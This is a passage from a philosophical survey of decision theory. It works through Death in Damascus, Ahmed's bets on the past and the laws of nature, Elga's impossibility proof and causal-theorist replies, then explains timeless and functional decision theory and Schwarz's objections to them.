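Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous, is a case of this kind. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, the world is deterministic, and Death predicts people perfectly by observing the world's past state in detail. He tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. His appointment book already names the city where he will look. She can stay, or she can pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. She survives if she and Death are in different cities, and survival is worth $1,000,000 to her.

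She knows that Death will be wherever she goes, so it seems obvious that she should stay and save the $1,000. Both EDT and FDT recommend this. An agent who follows CDT keeps the entry in the book fixed while she imagines each option. If d is the probability that the book says Damascus, then

- staying is worth (1 − d) × $1,000,000
- fleeing is worth d × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Because Death is never wrong, d should also be her probability of staying. If she is 90% sure that she will stay, she values staying at $100,000 and fleeing at $899,000, so she decides to flee. But now she should expect Death in Aleppo, so staying looks better.

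Joyce's answer, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* sets out in detail, is that the agent shouldn't act on her first calculation, because its result is evidence about what she will do, and so about where Death is. She should keep revising her beliefs until the calculation gives her no new information. This happens at d = 0.5005, when the two options are equally good. She then thinks it 50.05% likely that she will stay, and Joyce permits her to do either. Frank Arntzenius's agent ends up in a similar state of belief, but he thinks that CDT doesn't determine which act is rational.

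This answer gives the agent exact probabilities for her own options, so a causal theorist who justifies the cut in Spohn's way can't use it. Without those probabilities, the agent has no probability for the entry in the book either, and CDT can't rank staying and fleeing.

Arif Ahmed also pointed out an odd consequence of Joyce's answer. Suppose someone offers the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict how it will land, so she has a 50% chance of survival if she lets it choose her city. Without it she is certain to die. For an agent who follows CDT, using the coin is worth the average of staying and fleeing, minus $1. That average is $499,500 whatever d is, so using the coin is worth $499,499. At least one of the two cities must be worth $499,500 or more, so she refuses the coin.

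The causal theorist can defend this. The book already names one city, and the agent is free to go to the other. If it names Aleppo, she would live if she stayed in Damascus, and if it names Damascus, she would live if she fled to Aleppo. The coin can't alter the entry, and it only gives her an even chance of going to the safe city, which she could do for nothing. Her certainty that she will die is a prediction that she will go to the named city, and it doesn't show that she would die in the other.

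This is consistent, but harder to accept than in Newcomb's problem, where the causal theorist can say that one-boxers get rich because they find a full box, while she never had the chance of a million. People who buy the coin have no such advantage, because every agent faces two cities, one of which is safe. Half of those who buy the coin end up in the safe city, while everyone who refuses it dies. The agent refuses it because she compares it with a chance of escape that she is certain she won't take, and that would require a prediction drawn correctly from the past to be wrong.

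## Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

Death in Damascus requires a predictor who can infer the future from the past. Arif Ahmed devised two bets that raise similar problems for CDT without a predictor. In one, an agent bets on a fact about the past, and in the other she bets on a law of nature. She can influence neither, but if determinism is true, the past and the laws together entail how she will bet.

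### The bet on the past

Suppose that the agent is certain of determinism. Let P be the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the actual laws of nature, entails that she will keep her hand down. She must bet by either raising her hand or keeping it down. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives the payoffs as follows:

| | P is true | P is false |
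|---|---|---|
| She raises her hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| She keeps it down | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Raising her hand pays the agent $9 more whether P is true or false. She cannot influence what happened yesterday or the laws of nature, so if she follows CDT, she gives P the same probability, p, whichever option she considers. Raising her hand is then worth 11p − 1 dollars and keeping it down is worth 11p − 10, so she raises it.

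But P is true exactly when she keeps her hand down, so she wins $1 if she keeps it down and loses $1 if she raises it. EDT compares these two results and recommends keeping it down. Ahmed thinks this is clearly right, and Kment agrees, because raising her hand is like betting that she isn't making that very bet.

The argument for raising her hand is the same as the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But a predictor who is right 99% of the time will occasionally leave a million dollars for someone who takes both boxes, while nobody who raises her hand can win the $10.

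Schwarz is less sure about the verdict. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, he argues that loose descriptions of the case make it look easier than it is. If whoever offers the bet watches the agent's hand to find out whether P is true, her winnings depend on her hand and not on the past, so CDT also recommends keeping it down. A real conflict arises if she simply wants the distant past to have been of the kind that leads to her keeping her hand down, and she also enjoys raising it. To Schwarz, this case looks like Newcomb's problem, and he leans towards raising the hand.

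Sandgren and Williamson would call that choice wishful, but this may not persuade someone who would already take both boxes against a perfect predictor.

### The bet on the laws

The bet on the laws is harder to dismiss, and Schwarz shares Ahmed's view of it. Let L be a deterministic system of laws, such as Newton's, and suppose the agent's evidence makes her 90% confident that L is true. She can affirm L by raising her hand or deny it by keeping her hand down. She cares only about telling the truth, and values a true statement at 1 and a false one at 0. It seems obvious that she should affirm L.

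What CDT recommends depends on what would be true if she acted differently. On David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the past would have been the same until shortly before the act, and then a small "miracle" would have let her act differently. The miracle breaks the actual laws, though not the laws of the imagined world in which it happens. There are three cases:

- If L is true and she is going to affirm it, she will be right. If she had denied it, a miracle would have made L false, so she would have been right then too.
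- If L is true and she is going to deny it, she will be wrong. If she had affirmed it, a miracle would have made L false, so she would also have been wrong.
- If L is false, and would be false whatever she did, she is right to deny it and wrong to affirm it.

Let r be the probability that she will affirm L if it is true. Affirming L is worth 0.9r, and denying it is worth 0.9r + 0.1. The difference, 0.1, is the probability that L is false. More evidence for L narrows the gap, but an agent who follows this form of CDT denies L unless she is certain of it, even if she firmly believes it.

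*Decision-making under determinism* describes the excuse that someone who believes L but denies it would have to give a puzzled colleague. She would have to say that she had no way of telling the truth, because she was going to deny L, and L would have been false if she had affirmed it.

### Letting the past differ

Dorr's account of counterfactuals holds the laws fixed and lets the past differ, perhaps only in microscopic detail, so it gives Ahmed's answer to both bets. In the bet on the laws, L's truth value would have been the same whichever way she signalled, so she should affirm L. In the bet on the past, P would have been false if she had raised her hand, so she should keep it down.

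However, a small change to each bet brings the problem back. Kment keeps the payoffs of the bet on the past but changes the proposition. The agent now bets on whether the state the universe was actually in at noon yesterday, together with whatever the laws are, entails that she keeps her hand down. On Dorr's account, the laws would have been the same if she had raised her hand, and "actually in" picks out the same state in either case, so her act makes no difference to whether the proposition is true. CDT again recommends raising her hand, and she is again sure to lose.

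Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, describe a scientist who is convinced of determinism and must affirm or deny in a paper that the universe was once in a particular state. She is almost certain that it was. If Dorr is right that a different choice would have required a different past, CDT permits her to deny it anyway, just as Lewis's account permits her to deny L.

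Dorr points out that it isn't absurd to say that the exact arrangement of atoms long ago would have been different, since hardly anybody cares about that arrangement. But an agent who has bet money on it does care, so Dorr's account may be right about how we talk and still be a poor guide to betting.

### Elga's proof

A causal theorist might hope that some other account of counterfactuals handles every case. Elga (2021) proves in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that no such account will work for a large family of theories. In these theories, the value of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities that result from supposing that the agent takes it. Those probabilities must add up to 1 and must all go to possibilities in which she takes the option. EDT and most forms of CDT belong to this family.

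Elga uses two decisions in which the agent has the same beliefs but wants different things. One is a bet on a deterministic theory D, which the agent thinks is probably true. She affirms D by raising her hand.

In the other case, H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. The truth of H is worth a large amount, M, to her, and keeping her hand down is worth a small amount, T. Causal theorists should recommend keeping it down, since this gains her T whether or not H is true.

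When she supposes each act, her probabilities are:

| | H and D | H without D | D without H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because H and D together entail that she raises her hand, and D without H entails that she doesn't.

For her to affirm D, affirming it must be more likely to be true than denying it:

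a > d + f

For her to keep her hand down when she wants H to be true, we need

M(a + b) < Md + T

This has to hold however small T is compared with M, so a + b can't be more than d, and therefore a is at most d. But affirming D required a to be greater than d + f, so no theory in the family can give both answers.

EDT avoids the contradiction because an agent who follows it raises her hand in the second decision if M is large enough. Elga, a causal decision theorist, finds both answers attractive. He notes that Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which is outside the family, can give both, though it faces a proposed counterexample.

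Elga also shows that if she holds both H and D fixed, P(D) can't be more than 1/2. If supposing an act leaves the probability of D unchanged, a and e both equal P(D). If it also leaves the probability of H unchanged, a + b = d, so d is at least a. Since d + e + f = 1, it follows that 2P(D) ≤ 1. This is the raised-hand conflict expressed in probabilities. Anyone who thinks a deterministic theory is more likely than not must let her act bear on the past or on the laws.

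### Solomon's predetermination problem

That proof follows an argument by Toby Solomon, who has also shown how the mere possibility of predetermination can leave CDT with no advice to give. His argument has four premises:

1. The agent can't rule out that facts beyond her influence entail that she will keep her hand down, or that they entail that she will raise it.
2. If they entail that she keeps it down, her raising it is inconsistent with them, and an inconsistent combination has no sensible utility.
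3. The reasoning that supports taking both boxes requires her to give a state she can't influence the same probability whichever option she imagines.
4. A weighted average is undefined if one of its terms has no value but a weight above zero.

Premises 1 and 3 imply that the inconsistent combination gets some weight when she evaluates raising her hand. Premises 2 and 4 then imply that raising her hand has no expected utility, and neither does keeping it down. Pruss raised a similar problem for an agent in a deterministic world, but Solomon's agent need only think that something might have settled her choice in advance.

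The agent could assume while she deliberates that nothing has settled her choice, but that goes beyond her evidence. She could give inconsistent combinations no weight, but then she can't rely on the usual argument for taking both boxes whatever she believes about determinism. Or she could give them a utility anyway, as if she might win $10 by raising her hand, but then she gets Ahmed's bets wrong. Solomon presents this as a challenge for causal theorists, not a refutation of CDT.

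Joyce's reply to the bet on the past comes close to ruling out predetermination by assumption. He thinks that if each state the agent considers entails a single act, she is only finding out what she will do, so she doesn't face a real decision.

Sandgren and Williamson answer with a case in which an agent has three options and the past rules out only one of them. The first option pays $100, but only if the past prevents her from taking it. Each of the others pays $10 if the past allows her to take it. Two options are always left, so even by Joyce's standard she has a choice. Yet if she is confident enough that the past prevents her from taking the first option, ordinary CDT recommends that option, even though she could never gain anything by taking it.

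### Leaving out what the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson's own proposal, selective CDT, discards any outcome that the agent is certain would break a law of nature. She then rescales the remaining probabilities separately for each option and applies CDT as usual. The value of an option A is

U(A) = Σ C(K | not D_A) · u(A, K)

where C gives her degrees of belief, K runs over hypotheses about what her acts would lead to, and D_A is the claim that the true hypothesis is one on which A would break a law. In the bet on the past, this leaves only losing $1 for raising her hand and winning $1 for keeping it down. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem it leaves everything in place, so she takes both boxes.

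It is less clear what an agent should do when she is 99% sure that an outcome would break a law. If she discards outcomes only when she is certain they would break a law, she keeps this one, and raising her hand is again $9 better. The smallest doubt about determinism would then reverse the advice. Sandgren and Williamson also consider discarding an outcome when she is confident enough that it would break a law, or when she knows it would, but they don't choose between these. A confidence threshold also makes the advice change suddenly, and nobody has a good reason for setting the threshold at one level rather than another.

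Kment avoids the jump with a rule on which the agent holds fixed every fact her decision doesn't causally affect. He proves that following this rule amounts to mixing EDT and CDT. The agent uses EDT for the possibility that the unaffected facts settle her choice and CDT for the possibility that they don't. She then weights each result by how likely that possibility is, assuming that the option is compatible with those facts.

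This gets the bet on the past right, but the causal theorist may have to give up two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent thinks either choice equally likely, and the predictor is right 99% of the time whether or not the past settles her choice. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing, while under CDT two-boxing is worth only $1,000 more. One-boxing therefore comes out ahead if she thinks there is more than about a 0.2% chance that the past and the laws have settled her choice. If Dorr is right that determinism is a live possibility, almost everyone should take one box. Kment accepts that the answer depends on the agent's beliefs about determinism, but few causal theorists would expect it to depend on them so heavily.

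He also accepts that an agent should sometimes deny a deterministic theory, L, that she thinks is probably true. In his example, there is a 60% chance that L is true and she is determined to deny it, a 10% chance that L is true and she is determined to affirm it, and a 30% chance that L is false and nothing settles her choice. When she considers affirming L, she sets aside the case in which she is determined to deny it, which leaves a one in four chance of being right. When she considers denying L, she sets aside the case in which she is determined to affirm it, which leaves a one in three chance of being right. So she denies L, although she is 70% confident that it is true.

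### Keeping both the past and the laws

Selective CDT doesn't help with the original bet on the laws. The agent doesn't know whether L entails that she will affirm L or that she will deny it, so she isn't certain that any particular outcome would break a law. Williamson and Sandgren propose two ways of keeping the truth of L fixed while she considers both options.

They can allow impossible worlds, so that in the nearest world where she denies L, L and the actual past both hold, even though together they entail that she affirms L. Her denial would then be false, as it should be. These worlds must contain as few impossibilities as possible. Otherwise, in the nearest world where she doesn't affirm L, she might also affirm it.

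Like FDT, this solution gives up the claim that logic holds in every hypothetical, so a causal theorist who adopts it can't object to FDT merely because it uses impossible suppositions. The agent also has to put a value on contradictory outcomes. Williamson and Sandgren propose valuing an impossible world by the outcomes that hold in it, which works as long as the contradiction doesn't affect anything the agent cares about.

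Williamson and Sandgren's other proposal uses only possible worlds. When a scientist bets on L, she is betting that L is true in this, the actual world. If she had acted differently, L might have been false, but it would still have been true that L holds in this world. Someone could insist on a bet about whichever world would have resulted, but Williamson and Sandgren reply that this isn't a coherent decision. They think excluding such bets is only a minor drawback, because nobody has much reason to care about them.

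Under both proposals, ordinary CDT again gives the wrong answer in a version of the bet on the past, because the agent can now hold P fixed while she imagines raising her hand. Holding facts about the actual world fixed also allows her to bet that she won't take the very bet she is offered. Suppose a bet costs her $10 if she actually takes it and pays $100 if she actually doesn't. If q is the probability that she will take it, taking it has an expected value of 100 − 110q dollars under ordinary CDT. Refusing is worth nothing, so she takes the bet unless she is at least 91% sure that she will, even though anyone who takes it loses $10.

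Williamson and Sandgren therefore combine these proposals with selective CDT, which removes the $100 because she can't win it by taking the bet. The combination also gives a sensible answer if a physicist tells her that L entails that she won't affirm it. She should then deny L, even if she is almost certain of it, because if she affirmed L, it would have to be false.

Dmitri Gallow has also defended an account of counterfactuals on which neither the initial state of the universe nor the laws would have been different. By Dorr's argument, anyone who accepts both this account and determinism has to reject Closure.

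### Beliefs and contexts that change with the decision

Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts Elga's mathematics but denies that it refutes CDT. The proof uses the same probabilities in both decisions. Fusco points out that an agent who follows CDT may revise her beliefs about what she will do once she sees her options, much as Joyce's agent does in Damascus. The agent can therefore start both decisions with the same beliefs but have different beliefs when she acts.

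In Fusco's example, a woman in Hoboken can stay there tonight or take a free bus to Secaucus, and she is 75% sure that she will stay. A very good predictor has left her $10 in Hoboken if he predicted that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he predicted that she would go. Staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going $3.75, so she leans towards staying. This makes her more confident that the money is in Hoboken, so staying looks better still. Suppose the predictor had instead put $20 in her bank account if he predicted that she would stay, and left $5 in Secaucus whatever he predicted. CDT would then recommend going, and she would become increasingly confident that she would go. The same starting beliefs lead to different choices and different final beliefs in the two cases.

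If the agent has to face both of Elga's decisions at once, her beliefs can't differ between them. But then the payoffs add up, and keeping her hand down is no longer better in every case unless T is greater than the prize for telling the truth about D. Fusco concludes that causal theorists aren't committed to any one answer in the combined decision.

This is a good answer to the proof, but it doesn't solve the problem that the bet on the laws raises for Lewis's account. On that account, denying L was better by 0.1 whatever the value of r, so the agent gains nothing by changing her mind about what she will do. She still needs a different view of what would be true if she denied L.

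She could also change what she holds fixed from one decision to the next, keeping the laws when she bets on the laws and the past when she bets on the past. McNamara defends a contextual form of CDT, arguing that the usual version ignores how the truth of counterfactuals varies with context. Elga thinks this kind of approach is worth exploring but says it is hard to specify how the decision determines what to hold fixed, especially when someone bets on the past and the laws together. Without a general rule, she might be choosing whichever counterfactuals give the answer she wants.

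### What the bets show about EDT

Ahmed regards the two bets as counterexamples to CDT. They support EDT, which gives the answers he wants without a theory of counterfactuals because it gives no weight to combinations that the past and the laws rule out. According to Sandgren and Williamson, Ahmed also argues that a theory can't discard such combinations and still count as causal, because causal reasoning can concern worlds that we are certain differ from our own. Sandgren and Williamson reply that their agent discards an outcome because it would break a law, not because her act is evidence against it.

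EDT also gives a surprising result in a case from *Decision-making under determinism*. The agent has strong evidence both for L and for a claim about the early universe which, together with L, entails that she will keep her hand down. Keeping it down affirms that both claims are true, and raising it denies this. If she raises her hand, at least one of the claims must be false, so her denial is certain to be true, whereas if she keeps it down she is only very likely to be right. EDT therefore recommends raising her hand, even though she is almost certain that both claims are true.

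Most people would probably say that she should affirm it. But a defender of EDT can reply that anyone who denies it is sure to be right, just as anyone who raises her hand in the bet on the past is sure to lose. Someone who used this kind of reasoning against CDT can't easily reject it here.

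## Choosing the output of a function

CDT and EDT both have the agent imagine taking a different act, but they differ on what else should change with it. Logical decision theories have her imagine that her decision calculation had a different output. Her act then changes, along with everything else that follows from that output, such as an accurate prediction.

### From Drescher to timeless decision theory

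Yudkowsky and Soares list several forerunners of this idea, including Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). Drescher argued that an agent in a deterministic world can sensibly act for the sake of something her act doesn't cause, as people do when they take one box in Newcomb's problem. Another is a 2012 paper by Spohn, who had come to think that causal decision theorists, too, should take one box.

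*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) fits the idea into Pearl's causal graphs, starting from a puzzle about arithmetic. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. They will display their answers at the same moment, too far apart for a signal to pass between them. An observer has inspected every transistor in both and knows they work, but she hasn't done the multiplication. Someone she trusts tells her the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. She thinks each is equally likely and is sure the two displays will match.

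An ordinary causal graph can't represent these beliefs. The calculators came from the same factory, so the graph has arrows from the factory to each calculator and from each calculator to its display. Once the observer knows the full state of both calculators, she can learn nothing more about the displays from the factory, and the displays are independent in the graph. The graph therefore gives a 25% chance that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168. At that probability, a ticket paying $100 in that event would be worth $25, but she would be right to refuse it at ten cents.

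Yudkowsky adds a node for the answer to 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. The observer can know everything relevant about the physical calculators and still have logical uncertainty about this node, meaning she is uncertain about what follows from things she already knows. The node represents her uncertainty, which behaves as it would if the answer were a common cause of both displays, but Yudkowsky doesn't claim that numbers physically affect the calculators. An observer who could see every consequence of her beliefs wouldn't need the node.

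He then treats decisions the same way. Andy's mind runs on a computer, so others can copy it exactly. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies him and puts the copy through Newcomb's problem, then fills the closed box if the copy takes only that box. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. An observer who knows Andy's complete state at 7 a.m. might still be unable to calculate what he will do, but she would expect him and his copy to make the same choice. Her graph therefore needs a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with arrows to both choices.

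In TDT, Andy uses the observer's graph to make the decision himself. Yudkowsky counts this as an advantage because the agent, unlike one who follows CDT, describes herself as she would describe anyone else in her position. His short summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, states that an agent should choose as though she controlled the output of the computation she carries out, wherever else it runs. *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) quotes a wider rule that also covers other computations that depend on hers. FDT names this dependence and bases a formula on it.

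### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each "subjunctively depends" on that function. Their standard example is two calculators that display 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but each would display a different number if the sum were different. Anyone who sees one display can infer what the other shows, unless one of the calculators has a fault.

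They treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays. What she writes depends on the display causally, and also subjunctively, since she would have written something different if the display had been different. A coincidence involves neither relation. If her calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if she had bought a green one.

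A correlation can be strong enough for accurate predictions without any subjunctive dependence. In a case from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at the agent's eye colour. A blue-eyed agent who follows FDT takes both boxes, because the output of her decision function does not affect her eye colour. If the predictor had worked out how she reasons, she would take only one. Both predictors could be equally accurate, so she needs to know how they make their predictions as well as how often they are right.

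### The formula and Newcomb's problem

An agent who follows FDT picks the act a with the highest value of

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

where V is utility, P is her probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is what she has observed. CDT's formula was E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x). Both use Pearl's intervention, but on different nodes. CDT sets the act, and FDT sets the output of the decision function, which has arrows to the act and to everything else that depends on that output. The agent's observations also enter differently, as inputs to the function instead of facts that she conditions on, which matters when she can see into the boxes.

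The agent's graph includes the function she is computing as a variable. The apparent circularity is harmless because she needs only a name for the output, not its value. A theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself. She also needs the graph itself, which is a more serious requirement. Yudkowsky and Soares assume she already has it.

In Newcomb's problem, arrows go from the output to the act and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of the closed box. If the agent sets the output to one-boxing, the box has a 99% chance of being full. If she sets it to two-boxing, the chance is 1%. The values are

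- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

so she takes one box. EDT gives the same figures, but the two theories disagree about the smoking lesion, where FDT tells the agent to smoke. The lesion doesn't compute her decision function or predict its output, so her graph has no arrow from the output to cancer, and her chance of cancer is the same in both hypotheticals.

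An agent who knows that she follows FDT can be almost certain that the closed box is full, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she still shouldn't take the other box too. To imagine taking both, they say, she has to imagine that her decision function told her to, and in that case the predictor would probably have left the closed box empty. She refuses to imagine acting differently while her decision function's output stays the same, but she doesn't believe that her choice sends anything back in time. They compare the causal theorist's hypothetical to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

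The comparison describes CDT fairly, but it also helps the causal theorist. A broken calculator could display 3159 for that sum, although the sum could not be 3159. An agent using CDT therefore has to imagine something like a fault, which is at least possible, while an agent using FDT has to imagine something like different arithmetic.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a twin

Playing against her twin, the agent gets $1,000,000 if the twin cooperates, plus $1,000 if she herself defects. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that a dilemma like this is a Newcomb problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box.

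An agent who follows CDT holds her twin's choice fixed and defects for the extra $1,000. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000. An agent who follows FDT imagines each possible output of the function that she and her twin both compute. If it is "cooperate", she gets $1,000,000, and if it is "defect", she gets $1,000, so she cooperates.

The twin doesn't have to be perfect. Let q be the probability, in the agent's hypotheticals, that the twin's choice matches hers. Cooperating is then worth q × $1,000,000, and defecting is worth

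q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000

Cooperating is better if q is above 0.5005. But q must measure how far the twin's choice depends on the same function. If two strangers usually agree by coincidence, each should defect under FDT.

FDT also gives a reason to imagine the twin's code changing along with the agent's, the wider of the two suppositions that MacDermott and colleagues described. A function can't have two outputs for one input, so if the agents choose differently, at least one of them isn't computing the function correctly. This reason doesn't depend on the payoffs, so it avoids the circularity of picking a hypothetical because it favours cooperation. But it isn't conclusive, because if the function in fact outputs "cooperate", it is also impossible for it to output "defect" in both rooms.

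### Physical causes and mathematical facts

FDT is meant to be compatible with determinism because a single event can have both a physical and a mathematical explanation. The way a factory built a calculator explains why it adds, and arithmetic explains why its answer is 7336 and not 7335. The physical explanation is complete, since the state of the circuits and the laws of nature entail which digits appear, but they entail those digits because the circuits add correctly and the sum is 7336.

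A choice is supposed to work in the same way. Call the agent's decision function f and its present input x. FDT in effect divides the first of the four claims about the raised hand into two parts:

- The past and the laws entail that her brain computes f on input x, and that her hand does whatever the output says.
- As a matter of mathematics, the output f(x) is "keep it down".

Her upbringing and the state of her brain explain why her body computes this function rather than another. Mathematics determines what the function outputs. When she considers raising her hand, she holds the physical facts fixed and imagines that f(x) is "raise it". In the case she imagines, her past, the laws and her way of deciding are the same, but her hand goes up.

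Yudkowsky accepts that this is impossible. A computation has only one output, so an agent who compares several outputs is imagining several worlds, all but one of which are inconsistent. He defends this by saying that she doesn't yet know which worlds are inconsistent, whereas a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem imagines worlds that she could already recognise as impossible. As with the earlier appeal to ignorance, the agent still can't work out from this what else would be true if the output were different.

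The agent can't change the output and nothing else in mathematics. Someone could start with yesterday's state of the world and use the laws of nature to calculate forward, step by step, without mentioning f, and would end with the hand down. If every step comes out as it actually does, the hand stays down whatever value f(x) is supposed to have. So the agent must also imagine that some of the steps come out differently. Ahmed's bet on the past raises the question of which mathematical facts change with the output and which stay the same.

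### The bet on the past

In that bet, P is the proposition that yesterday's state and the laws entail that the agent keeps her hand down. Under CDT, she should raise it, although everyone who does so loses. Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss the bet in their paper, so the following application of their rule is not theirs.

P depends on what yesterday's state was, what the laws are, and what the two together entail. Lewis lets the laws vary with the act and Dorr lets the past vary, but an agent who follows FDT can hold both fixed and imagine that they entail something else. They entail that her brain computes f on x and that her hand obeys, so they entail that her hand stays down exactly when f(x) is "keep it down". This gives her two hypotheticals:

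- If f(x) is "raise it", her hand goes up, P is false, and she loses $1.
- If f(x) is "keep it down", her hand stays down, P is true, and she wins $1.

She keeps her hand down, which is the answer Ahmed wants. She keeps claim 3, that the past and the laws are as they actually are, but gives up part of claim 4, because some things that actually follow from the past and the laws no longer do.

The published analysis of Death in Damascus supports this use of the rule. An agent who follows FDT imagines that Death's book would have named a different city if she had decided differently. Death is absent from the bet on the past, but the bet still depends on the fact he would have calculated. Anyone who used yesterday's state of the world to work out whether P is true would have to reproduce the agent's deliberation, much as the predictor did by running a copy of Andy.

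But Death's book is a physical object, so in Damascus the agent also imagines a different past. The same would happen here if someone had written down a prediction of her bet before noon yesterday, because the state of the world at noon would then include the prediction. Claim 3 holds in full only if nothing in the past depends on the output of her function.

Applied in this way, FDT does well on the other bets. Kment's revised bet, which caused trouble for Dorr by referring to the state the universe was *actually* in, makes no difference to an FDT agent because she holds that state fixed. In the bet on the laws, the agent is 90% confident of L, and the truth of L doesn't depend on her output. Affirming L is therefore worth 0.9 and denying it 0.1, so she affirms it. She also affirms the pair of claims about the laws and the early universe that she would deny under EDT, because she is almost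 certain of both and holds both fixed.

An agent who follows FDT doesn't give both of the answers that Elga wanted. In his second decision, the agent badly wants the state of the world in 1900, together with the theory D, to entail that she raises her hand. If she follows FDT, she imagines that, at least if D is true, this entailment would hold if she raised her hand, so she raises it when the prize is large enough. Like an agent who follows EDT, she escapes Elga's contradiction by doing what causal theorists think is a mistake.

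All these results depend on which way the arrow between P and f(x) points. According to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, a timeless agent doesn't revise her beliefs about anything upstream of her output, physical or logical. She takes the starting state of her computation as given and draws no further conclusions about what produced it, so her past stays fixed. But P is partly a fact about what follows from what, and someone has to decide whether it is upstream or downstream of f(x). If it is downstream, she keeps her hand down and wins. If it is upstream, its probability is the same in both hypotheticals, and raising her hand looks $9 better, as it does on CDT.

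There is a good case for putting P downstream of f(x), since what the past and the laws entail about her hand depends on how her deliberation comes out. But given the past and the laws, P and "f(x) is 'keep it down'" are equivalent, and their equivalence doesn't show which depends on the other. No experiment can show this either, as with the sum on the two calculators. FDT avoids the choice between varying the past and varying the laws, but it needs an answer to a similar question about mathematical facts.

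### Schwarz's objection

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* includes parts of a referee's report in which he recommended major revisions to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. One of his complaints is that FDT has the agent ask "a different question" from the one she faces. She wants to know what would happen if she took one box, but FDT has her consider what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. Schwarz thinks Yudkowsky and Soares often write as if these questions were the same.

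If they are the same, he argues, FDT is a form of CDT, because many causal theorists already value an option by what would be the case if the agent chose it. It is also an implausible one. Suppose the closed box is empty. We would naturally say that an agent who took only that box would get nothing, but FDT implies that she would probably get a million.

Under FDT, the agent asks which output of her decision function would be best. If that is a different question from which act would be best, it is unclear why she should care about the answer. Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under FDT, she should refuse, because a blackmailer who could foresee a refusal would probably have left her alone. But Schwarz points out that she is already being blackmailed and can't choose to avoid it.

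An FDT theorist can reply that when an agent follows FDT, working out the recommendation *is* her deliberation, not a way of looking up an outside verdict that she could then ignore. Yudkowsky and Soares phrase her question as "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?", which is close to what anyone asks while making up her mind. The causal theorist instead considers what would happen if the agent's body did something other than what her deliberation concluded. That then looks like the odder question, because such an act would be a slip, and she isn't trying to decide whether to slip.

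I think this reply works as long as the only deliberation involved is her own. It is weaker when the supposition also covers other people's deliberation. In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man might never have existed, and he would rather exist and be miserable. So under FDT he should have the child, and his life is much worse than if he had followed CDT.

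The formula offers a partial defence. The agent intervenes on the function's output for one particular set of probabilities, graph and observations. The father presumably had different beliefs and evidence, so he computed the function on a different input, and the intervention could leave his choice unchanged. But *Cheating Death in Damascus* also requires similar algorithms to vary together, because predictors seldom have an exact copy of the agent. If a rough copy in a predictor's head counts, a father who reasoned in much the same way may count too. Schwarz raises a related worry that an agent who supposes a different output for one problem needs to know whether the outputs for other problems stay the same. Otherwise FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of some other act elsewhere.

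He also asks why the agent has to suppose something impossible. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box. Such a person could exist, but in a deterministic world she would need a different past or different laws, so this gives up claim 3 and keeps claim 4. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They reject it because she would also have to imagine every predictor of her actual function treating it as if it behaved like the new one, which is again impossible.

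That answer is unconvincing when the predictor studied the agent herself. If he had studied a different kind of person, he would have made a different prediction, and that could have happened. The answer is more convincing in the case of the twin. If only the agent were a different kind of person, her twin's choice would stay the same. To make both choices change, she has to suppose that both of them are different, and she needs some reason to link the two. FDT's reason is that they compute the same function.

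## Supposing that a function gives an output it does not give

When an agent who follows FDT compares two outputs of her decision function, at least one of her hypotheticals is a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" part is impossible. She still has to work out what else would be true if that part were true.

### What changes with a wrong answer

An agent decides whether to raise her hand using a toy function, f, which squares a number and outputs "raise it" if the square is odd and "keep it down" if it is even. Her current input is 4, so the square is 16 and f(4) is "keep it down". A predictor has left her $100 if he expected her to raise her hand, and nothing otherwise. How much would raising it be worth?

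The answer depends on how the predictor works and on where the agent imagines the arithmetic going wrong. One predictor does the multiplication. Another knows that even numbers have even squares, so he only checks whether 4 is even. Both are always right. If the agent imagines that 4 × 4 is 17, the first predictor would have expected a raised hand, but the second would not, because 4 is still even. If she imagines instead that 4 is odd, both would have expected it. Both are ways of supposing that f(4) is "raise it", but against the second predictor, raising her hand is worth nothing if she imagines that 4 × 4 is 17 and $100 if she imagines that 4 is odd.

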